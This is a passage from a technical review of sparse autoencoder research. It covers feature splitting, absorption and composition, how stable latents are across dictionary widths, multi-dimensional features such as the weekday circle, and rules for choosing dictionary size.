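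The best-known example of splitting involves base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for it in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. One of the three responds mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The latent for digits exists partly because of how the text is cut into tokens. Two digits in a row would usually form a single token, so the token after a digit token probably isn't made of digits. Few people would have listed this as a feature in advance, but it helps the model predict the next token.

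Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises this set with roughly one latent per cluster. If so, the exact width matters less than it seems. But the clusters don't form a neat tree, because latents at one width can merge as well as split at the next. Clusters can also become very large. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

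Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l, and an analyst can easily pool the two. Splitting is more of a problem if the model itself uses the broad category. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. The model may still rely on a general punctuation feature, but no latent now represents it.

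### Latents with gaps

Sometimes the broad latent remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that specific word activated instead.

The direction of the "short" latent contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's does. But the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes about the same amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed this component, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the word's first letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a latent for female names comes to mean "female name except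 for Lily" because Lily has its own latent.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let a₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and a₂ the direction for "short". Suppose they are perpendicular, have length 1 and are each active at strength 1. With one latent for each, the word "short" costs 1 + 1 = 2 in summed activations. Now add δ times a₁ to the direction of the "short" latent, and lower the activation of the "starts with S" latent to 1 − δ. The reconstruction is still exact:

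(1 − δ)a₁ + (a₂ + δa₁) = a₁ + a₂

The cost is now 2 − δ. It is lowest at δ = 1, when the "starts with S" latent is silent.

Chanin and colleagues give this proof. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the proof covers only one family of dictionaries, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. In the proof, the direction a₂ + δa₁ can also be longer than 1, which many SAEs don't allow. That restriction wouldn't prevent absorption, because if the direction is rescaled to length 1, the penalty at δ = 1 is √2 (about 1.41), which is still less than 2.

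Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the broader one. If the broader feature varied in strength, its latent still activated weakly when both features were present.

To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly but on which none of the latents for that letter activated. They counted absorption when a single other latent clearly carried the information instead. They found it in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average rates of up to about 0.35. Chanin and colleagues consider their measure conservative because it ignores cases where several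 latents carry the information together or where the main latent still activates, but more weakly.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". The example above has two features and two latents, so the count is right even though one latent doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

In 2025 Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka SAEs as a remedy for absorption. The researcher chooses several nested dictionaries, such as the first 2,000 latents, the first 8,000 and all 32,000, and trains each to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the "starts with S" latent didn't activate on "short", the smallest dictionary would reconstruct that word badly, so training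 discourages this failure. Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. The researcher still has to choose the nested sizes, so the method doesn't settle how wide a dictionary should be.

### Latents that fuse independent features

Absorption occurs when one feature implies another, or nearly does. Independent features can also merge into a single latent, which researchers call composition. In Lewis Smith's example of coloured shapes, a dictionary can have six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, or nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

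The sparsity penalty is lower with the dictionary of nine than with the dictionary of six. Suppose the six directions are perpendicular, have length 1 and are active at strength 1. A blue square then activates two of the six latents, for a penalty of 2. In the dictionary of nine, the direction for blue squares is (blue + square)/√2, and it must be active at √2 to give the same vector. The reconstruction is exact in both cases, but the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active latents from two to one. In general, fusing r such features reduces the penalty from r to √r. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but a fused latent frees one of its k places for another latent.

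Fusing features takes many latents because each combination needs its own. If the shapes also come in three sizes, there are nine features but 27 combinations. A small dictionary can't hold all the combinations, but a large one has room for at least the common ones. A larger dictionary can therefore match the model's own features less closely than a smaller one.

Fusion works less well when features vary in strength. If blue is at 1.5 and square at 0.5, the fused latent's best reconstruction has both at 1. The squared error is then 0.5, a fifth of the vector's squared length, whereas separate latents can reconstruct the vector exactly. Fusion should therefore be most common among features whose strengths rise and fall together.

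These calculations show which dictionaries have a low loss, but training doesn't always produce them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 SAEs trained on artificial data from a known dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed the data nearly perfectly, but none recovered the whole dictionary, and none showed the merging that theory predicts.

### Stitching dictionaries together

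In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach a definitive list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. The average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44, and the reconstruction error fell with each increase in width, from 2.72 to 1.14.

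Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. The error should fall if an added latent carries new information, and rise if the smaller dictionary already represents what the latent carries, because the reconstruction then includes it twice. There are too many combinations of latents to test, so they sort the larger dictionary's latents by cosine similarity to those in the smaller one. A latent is "novel" if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise.

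Bussmann and Leask checked this rule on the two smallest dictionaries by adding each latent from the larger one (1,536 latents) individually to the smaller one (768 latents).

| Highest similarity to a latent in the smaller dictionary | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| More than 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

The rule classifies 657 latents as novel and is right about 96% of them, but it is right about only 68% of the others. The latents' effects on the error suggest that 909 are novel. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Bussmann and Leask call the rule's threshold somewhat arbitrary.

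The rule can count a latent as novel when it contains nothing new. A latent that fuses two perpendicular features equally has a similarity of 0.707 to each, just above the threshold. If it fuses three, the similarity drops to 0.577, so the latent counts as novel. Splitting can cause the same mistake. In the discussion below their post, Bussmann and Leask describe a latent for weekdays in the dictionary of 768 that becomes separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the dictionary of 49,152. The weekday direction is close to the average of the day directions. If the seven day directions were perpendicular, their average would have a similarity of only 0.38 to each, and the rule would count seven new features.

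Leask and colleagues then turned smaller dictionaries into larger ones in two stages. They first added the novel latents one at a time, which lowered the error but raised the number of active latents. Then they replaced groups of latents in the smaller dictionary with similar ones from the larger, which generally lowered the number of active latents. They went from 768 latents to 12,288 this way in four steps. They did the same with two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, using a threshold of 0.4 instead.

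The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Differences between training runs probably don't explain them, since Leask and colleagues found a match above 0.7 for 94% of latents when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. Some latents in the larger dictionaries were similar to several latents in the smaller one, as would be expected if they were combinations of those latents.

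### A dictionary of directions

To find out whether large dictionaries contain compositions, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-dictionary, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-dictionary had 2,304 entries, with about four active per direction, and explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

Many of the decompositions make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system breaks down into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by giving the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the entries for one latent and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

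The entries also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each entry with its closest ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. They therefore regard many latents in large dictionaries as combinations of latents from small ones. They conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist at all, and acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

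The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence against atomic features. The meta-dictionary leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, so the Einstein latent contains much more than its listed entries. A sum of directions can also often be interpreted in more than one way. Monday can be the weekday direction plus something specific to Monday, or the weekday direction can be the average of seven directions that are more basic, one for each day. We can't tell from the directions alone which description is closer to what the model does.

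### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues argue that latents can be unstable even if the set of atoms is fixed. In their view, a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms should contain the most common ones, and a larger dictionary should keep those and add rarer ones. They call this the recovery principle.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and rank the atoms from most to least common. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms after the m-th. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary of m latents recovers atom i whenever

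pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or on the total number of atoms. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass the test.

They explain the idea with a very small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent a single word for the pair. But that word is awkward for describing a tree without a sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful once the two sometimes appear apart.

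The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of m, the number of latents. Widening a dictionary from 4,096 to 131,072 latents, a 32-fold increase, would raise the number of covered atoms less than sixfold. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also assumes that the SAE reconstructs nearly as well as possible, that it allows the right number of active latents, and that no atom always accompanies another.

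A further theorem covers families of one parent atom and two child atoms, where the parent is active whenever a child is. In a large enough dictionary, some latent is active on nearly the same inputs as the parent, and others match the children. Smaller dictionaries may lose the parent for a while. Take a pet atom with children for cats and dogs:

- With one latent for the family, the best direction is a mixture of all three atoms, and it is active for every pet.
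- With two latents, the best directions are pet plus cat and pet plus dog, so no latent is active for every pet.
- With three latents, of which two can be active at once, each atom can have its own.

Peng and colleagues call the mixtures molecules. For example, one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 latents responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. In the dictionary of 131,072, the three topics have separate latents.

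### Three tests on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested the principle on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so a computer can search for texts with similar meanings. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072 latents. They allowed 32 active latents per text in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 in larger dictionaries of up to 32,768, and 128 in the two largest.

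The first test measures whether latents persist as dictionaries grow. A latent persists if it has a match in every larger dictionary. Matches must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and no two latents can share one. For three of the Gemini dictionaries, Peng and colleagues also trained a second SAE of the same size from a different random start.

| Width | Gemini, matched in a second run | Gemini, persistent | Nemotron, persistent |
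|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% | 51% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% | 69% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% | 39% |

The main result, in the middle row, is that about 70% of the directions in the dictionary of size 4,096 have matches in all five larger dictionaries. Persistence is much lower at 32,768, but for Gemini that is mostly because training becomes less repeatable. Even a second run at that size matches only 54% of the latents. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the principle predicts.

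The figures depend somewhat on the method. When Peng and colleagues compared latents by their activations across texts instead of by their directions, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents in the dictionary of 4,096 persisted. With 128 active latents instead of 32 in that dictionary, 59% of the directions persisted for Gemini and 64% for Nemotron.

For the second test, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of collections, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal components. Shared data may partly explain the upper end of this range, since one collection contains all the texts in the other four. But two of the pairs have no datasets in common, and even the lowest figure is far above the median for principal components. Principal components are a weak baseline,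 though, because they depend directly on the correlations in each collection.

The third test used three known hierarchies: first letters and two-letter prefixes of words, continents and countries, and the ranks of biological classification. For each category, Peng and colleagues found the single latent that detected it best. On average, detection was most accurate in the two largest dictionaries at every level of all three hierarchies, so broad categories didn't disappear for good as the dictionary grew.

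Some features disappeared temporarily. The table shows how often the Gemini latent for words starting with "a" was active on words with four different beginnings.

| Width | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

When the dictionary has 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each include part of the "a" direction, just as the "short" latent includes part of the "starts with S" direction. When the dictionary has 131,072 latents, the general "a" latent reappears.

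However, the largest dictionary also allowed four times as many active latents as the 2,048-latent dictionary. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents in smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared, although they didn't retrain the 2,048-latent one. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs absorb more. The return of the general latent therefore isn't good evidence for an effect of width.

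Large dictionaries can contain both broad and narrow latents. In the largest Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent is usually active whenever a narrower one is, such as "food" and "potatoes", or "potatoes" and "hash browns". They argue from this that scaling ordinary SAEs reduces the need for designs with a built-in hierarchy, such as Matryoshka SAEs.

### What remains in conflict

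| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | One layer each of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, token by token | Embeddings of whole texts from two models |
| Widths | 768 to 98,304 (GPT-2); 16,384 and 32,768 (Gemma) | 512 to 131,072 |
| Active latents | About 35 to 44 at every width | 32, rising to 128 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.7 (GPT-2); 0.4 (Gemma) | 0.7 |
| Main comparison | Which latents in the larger dictionary are new? | Which latents in the smaller dictionary survive? |

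Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the last row. If a dictionary doubles in size and every old latent survives, half of its latents are still new, so high persistence is compatible with many novel latents. Small dictionaries are incomplete according to both papers.

According to Leask and colleagues, large dictionaries combine features that smaller ones keep apart, whereas Peng and colleagues expect small dictionaries to contain the mixtures and large ones to separate them. Both effects could be real under different sparsity settings. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the width grew 128-fold while the number of latents active at once stayed at about 40, so the extra latents were useful mainly for rare features and for combinations. But nobody knows how many features are active at once in GPT-2, so it isn't clear that 40 latents is too few.

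The choice of model may matter as well. Developers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together, which could favour stable topics such as food and music. GPT-2's activations also have to carry information about grammar and the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions next on the residual stream of language models.

A threshold of 0.7 also makes it easy for a latent to count as persistent. The molecule "pet plus cat" has a similarity of 0.707 to the pet atom, so a pet latent can pass even if the larger dictionary has no latent that is active for all pets. The comparison of activations is better evidence on this point and gives somewhat lower figures at 4,096.

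A small meta-dictionary could help decide between the two accounts. As width and the number of active latents grow together, it should explain less and less of the variance in the latents' directions if large dictionaries separate the atoms, but keep explaining a large share if they mostly add combinations. In a related result, Peng and colleagues found that the median cosine similarity among the Gemini latents for prefixes starting with "a" fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, which suggests that the directions no longer share a common part. But the number of active latents also doubled between those two dictionaries.

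Even if the recovery principle is right, it predicts only that a larger dictionary will keep the atoms a smaller one found. Neither the principle nor the three tests establish how many atoms there are.

### How this differs from factor splitting

Splitting resembles what happens when factor analysts extract too many factors and a verbal factor breaks into separate reading and spelling factors. Stitching has a counterpart in Goldberg's diagrams of related components. Like Bricken and colleagues' clusters, these diagrams don't always form a tree.

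The comparison with factor analysis fails for absorption, in which a broad SAE latent can be inactive on exactly the inputs where a narrow one is active. In factor analysis, every pupil has a score on every factor, so a verbal factor can't be switched off for the pupils who are good at spelling.

It also fails for composition. Suppose each object has one of three colours and, independently, one of three shapes, and is represented by the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. The colours vary in only two dimensions around their average, and so do the shapes, so the covariance matrix has rank four. Factor analysis of noiseless data would therefore find four factors. An SAE can still use nine latents, one for each coloured shape, because it is rewarded for shorter descriptions even when the extra latents explain no additional variance.

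## How should a feature with several dimensions be counted?

Feature splitting is simplest to describe when a feature is a single direction, but some features need a plane or a larger subspace. In the best-known case, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. The number of features in that circle depends on the unit of counting.

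| Unit | Count for the days of the week |
|---|---|
| Features | 1 |
| Dimensions | 2, or 3 including the feature's strength |
| Values | 7 |
| Latents | From one to dozens, depending on the dictionary |

The number of latents is the least stable of these, because the single weekday latent in Bussmann and Leask's smallest GPT-2 dictionary split into separate days in a much larger one. Mistral 7B has a similar circle of months, for which *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) identified 77 latents that respond to the names of the twelve months.

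### When a plane holds one feature

Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation splits its coordinates into two statistically independent sets, or if a fraction of its values lies in a lower-dimensional slice, such as a line within a plane. A circle is not reducible in the first way because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to two values, however we turn the axes.

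The definition makes the count depend on the data. If latitude and longitude were independent, a map of places would be two features. Real places aren't spread evenly over the globe, so strictly the map is one feature. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how reducible a feature is, and they concede that this measure may be subjective.

To search for such features, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the weekday circle ranked 9th for irreducibility, a circle of twentieth-century years ranked 15th, and the months ranked 28th.

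They also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can often complete sentences like "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle and replacing the rest of the activation with an average changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems.

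### Rotation inside the plane

Each latent has a single direction, but no direction in a circle's plane is better than the others. If points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and latents point both ways along two perpendicular axes, rotating the axes within the plane changes neither the reconstruction nor the average sparsity penalty. The activations add up to 4/π, or about 1.27, on average at any angle. For seven equally spaced points, this average differs by less than 1% between the best and worst axes. When Engels and colleagues trained a ten-latent SAE on an artificial circle, the latents spread out around it, with "no natural/canonical choice of feature directions".

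The penalty favours more latents. If each point uses only its two nearest latents, eight evenly spaced latents lower the average sum from 1.27 to 1.05, and 24 lower it to 1.01. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version for a feature spread evenly over a sphere. Unless the penalty is too strong, adding any direction in the feature's subspace lowers the best achievable loss, even if the existing directions already span it.

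Their proof doesn't cover TopK, but a tight limit on active latents can have a similar effect. If only one latent can be active for the circle, reconstructing every point to within 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and to within 5% takes 63. If two can be active at once, four latents reconstruct the circle perfectly.

### A ring or seven spokes

The circle of weekdays may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that positions between days represent times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as much as clock times did.

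The shift also barely changed the model's predictions. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. When a text was ambiguous between two days, the activation usually moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring.

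Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven discrete states. They caution that weekdays are discrete to begin with, so colours or temperatures might behave differently. If they are right about weekdays, a dictionary with one latent per day isn't obviously a bad description. Seven exact points also don't meet the strict definition of an irreducible feature, because a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the cases.

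### When common features take up the latents

Extra latents on a common circle might leave too few for rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study this with a model of how an SAE divides its latents among features. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then

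Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ), where Σ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, L(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on it, and N is the dictionary's width. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption violates the first assumption.

Suppose first that every feature is a single direction with constant strength. One latent is enough to represent each feature, and a second would not help. The best SAE with N latents therefore has one for each of the N most common features, so the number of features it finds equals its width.

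Now suppose that every feature is a manifold, and that two power laws hold:

- The frequency pᵢ of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), so a larger α makes rare features much rarer than common ones.
- The loss L(n) on each feature is n^−β, so a small β means that the loss keeps falling slowly as latents are added.

In the best allocation, one more latent must be worth the same on every feature that has any. The gain from an extra latent on feature i is proportional to pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+β), which gives

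nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is greater than α, γ is below 1. The common features can't take a fixed share of the latents, because the rarer ones together need more and more of them, so the number of features discovered, D(N), grows in proportion to N.

If β is less than α, γ is above 1 and the common features keep a fixed share however wide the dictionary becomes. The growth law is then

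D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, for instance, a dictionary ten times as wide represents only 5.4 times as many features. In a very wide dictionary, about 30% of the latents represent the most common feature.

A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature is a manifold, every other feature needs one latent, and α is 0.5. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

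A β of about 0.05 reproduces these numbers. At that value, the three-millionth feature is about five billion times rarer than the first, and finding it lowers the loss no more than adding a 97-millionth latent for the first feature.

### Why real dictionaries may escape

Nobody knows α or β for a real language model. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often they activate. Frequency fell with rank at exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, and they inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative. Any positive β would then exceed α, and the number of features discovered would grow in proportion to the SAE's width. Both estimates of α are uncertain because splitting and absorption change how often latents activate.

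Their main evidence for escape comes from β. When they trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres, the loss fell very slowly, with β at about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. The second case is more realistic, since the weekday feature varies in strength in this way.

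The encoder may explain the difference, because a ReLU latent with a fixed positive threshold can't cover the same short arc of a circle at every feature strength, which is the circle's radius. Suppose the latent activates when the input's component along its direction exceeds 0.9. At radius 1, it activates within about 26 degrees of that direction. At radius 2, it activates within about 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never activates.

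That argument may not apply to TopK SAEs, which select latents by rank instead of by a fixed threshold. Scaling up the input leaves that ranking largely unchanged. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs in these experiments.

Michaud and colleagues also looked directly for crowded latents. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, each would point in almost the same direction as its neighbours. In Gemma Scope SAEs, few latents had such close neighbours. In one SAE where some did, the neighbours were dead. An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had more near-identical pairs, though these could be duplicates. They leave open whether real SAEs waste thousands of latents this way.

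### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examine how SAEs divide up individual manifolds. They distinguish three outcomes:

- In capture, a fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole manifold, with no more latents than its subspace has dimensions.
- In clean tiling, which they call shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold and few are active at once.
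- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping stretches, several are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole.

Capture is a strict standard. Michaud and colleagues' compact solution, which uses two latents per dimension, would not meet it because latents pointing in opposite directions are never active together.

To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The manifolds were of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and each input combined four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active on each input. For each manifold, they picked as many latents as its subspace has dimensions and measured how much of the manifold those latents reconstructed.

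This score was highest with about four active latents. With fewer, the SAEs split manifolds among unrelated latents, and with many more, they diluted them. Even the best setting was a compromise, because each manifold needs between two and three dimensions on average, so capturing four manifolds at once would take about ten active latents.

Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They used sentences that vary one quantity at a time, such as temperature, age, colour or the year. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of each manifold even when there were already many more latents than dimensions, which they take as evidence of dilution. When the year varied, most SAEs had some latents that respond to the final digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that respond to the decade.

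These dictionaries therefore use more latents per manifold than they need. That alone doesn't mean discovery falls behind, which depends on whether common manifolds keep taking a large share of the latents as the dictionary grows.

### Putting latents back into groups

If several latents share a manifold, an analyst could try to find the group and count it once. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues object that latents capturing a plane may be perpendicular, so cosine similarity can miss that they belong together. They use the latents' patterns of activity instead.

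For each input, they set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the link between latents i and j that remains after allowing for all the others. These links are positive when latents capture a manifold together and negative when they tile it cleanly, since one is then active only where the other isn't. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative links.

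An algorithm then groups latents with strong positive or negative links into communities. A final check keeps only the communities whose activations vary mainly in a few dimensions.

In the artificial data, the communities matched the true manifolds most clearly with about 8 to 16 active latents. In one Llama dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. In a comparison of five ways to measure links, the Ising model and a simpler measure of joint activity did better than cosine similarity, but the comparison used only three manifolds and three latents for each. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround, because diluted latents blur the pattern of links.

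### Whether groups give a steadier count

Individual groups of latents do seem more stable than individual latents. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents' directions matched poorly across different SAEs, but the SAEs represented the geometry of a particular manifold similarly. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied also shared a reproducible subspace, although it was far too large to count as one feature.

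Another approach is to build groups into the dictionary from the start. A block-sparse featurizer, which *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies to image models, switches whole groups of directions on and off. Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA works similarly for language models. They prove that for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution uses one group that spans exactly the feature's subspace, if the group is large enough and the penalty on its dimension is not too strong. The axes inside the group remain arbitrary, as *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out for block-sparse featurizers.

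The researcher has to choose a maximum dimension for each group. Dalili and Mahdavi gave each GPT-2 group six dimensions. Cutting this to two raised the average absorption across ten families of concepts, such as months and countries, from 24% to 43%. Their penalty is meant to remove unneeded dimensions, but it left some in place in artificial data, where groups matched to one-dimensional features still had an effective dimension of 4.2.

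Groups can also merge features or split them. One of the GPT-2 groups responds to days, months, years and seasons, which could count as one feature for time or as four. In Mistral 7B, eight groups respond to the names of months, which is far fewer than 77 latents but still more than one.

Researchers often also choose the total number of groups. SASA had 4,096 groups for GPT-2, while *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) reports results with 75 groups on image models. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the 16,384 latents of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary into 512 clusters and then into 768. Levinson chose the number of corners in each cluster's shape by looking for a bend in the error curve, much as Cattell did with eigenvalues.

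Thirteen clusters looked promising, but so did three clusters of random latents. In five of the thirteen, and none of the random ones, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single latent did. The other eight might only be groups of latents that cover neighbouring cases without sharing a feature.

Engels and colleagues' method for Mistral 7B requires a similarity threshold rather than a preset number of groups. At a threshold of 0.5, the 65,536 latents formed about 2,700 groups. The weekday group remained over a fairly wide range of thresholds, but the total number of groups changed with the threshold, since a low enough one puts all the latents in one group and a high enough one leaves each latent on its own.

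## Is there a principled rule for choosing the dictionary's size?

Many researchers choose a dictionary's width by trying a few. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in medical scans, compares dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation vector and settles on 16. The narrowest dictionary had broad latents that were harder to interpret, and many latents in the widest were dead.

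A more principled rule could either find the width that works best for some purpose or estimate how many features the model has. To tell which of these a rule does, we need to know what it optimises, what it assumes, and whether it returns a finite number on a real model.

### An elbow in the reconstruction error

The simplest rule, borrowed from Cattell's scree test, is to plot reconstruction error against dictionary width and stop where the curve bends. This rule can't identify a particular width if the error follows a power law. For example, if the error is proportional to N^−0.5, where N is the width, each doubling multiplies the error by 2^−0.5, or about 0.71, whether the dictionary grows from 1,000 latents to 2,000 or from 1 million to 2 million.

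This curve still seems to have an elbow when plotted, because it falls steeply on the left and gently on the right. A common way to locate the elbow is to draw a straight line between the ends of the curve and find the point on the curve farthest below the line. For widths from 1,000 to 64,000, that point is at about 10,900. For widths from 16,000 to 1,024,000, it is at about 174,000. The elbow's position therefore depends only on which widths the researcher tested.

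Curves from real models also haven't shown a clear bend. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the error fell by an average of 12% per doubling over seven doublings. Gao and colleagues fit their GPT-4 results with a power law in training compute plus a constant. The constant makes the curve flatten, but only gradually.

A power law doesn't show that the number of features is infinite. Suppose each feature is a single direction, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to i^−1.5, and a dictionary of N latents holds the N most common. If the features never run out, the remaining error is roughly proportional to N^−0.5. If there are only M features, it is proportional to

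N^−0.5 − M^−0.5

The curve for a finite total M is only 10% below the endless curve when the width is a hundredth of M, and 50% below when the width is a quarter of M. On logarithmic axes, a finite total would therefore make the curve drop faster and faster rather than flatten, and the change would be hard to see until the dictionary was fairly close to the right size.

### Waiting for latents to die

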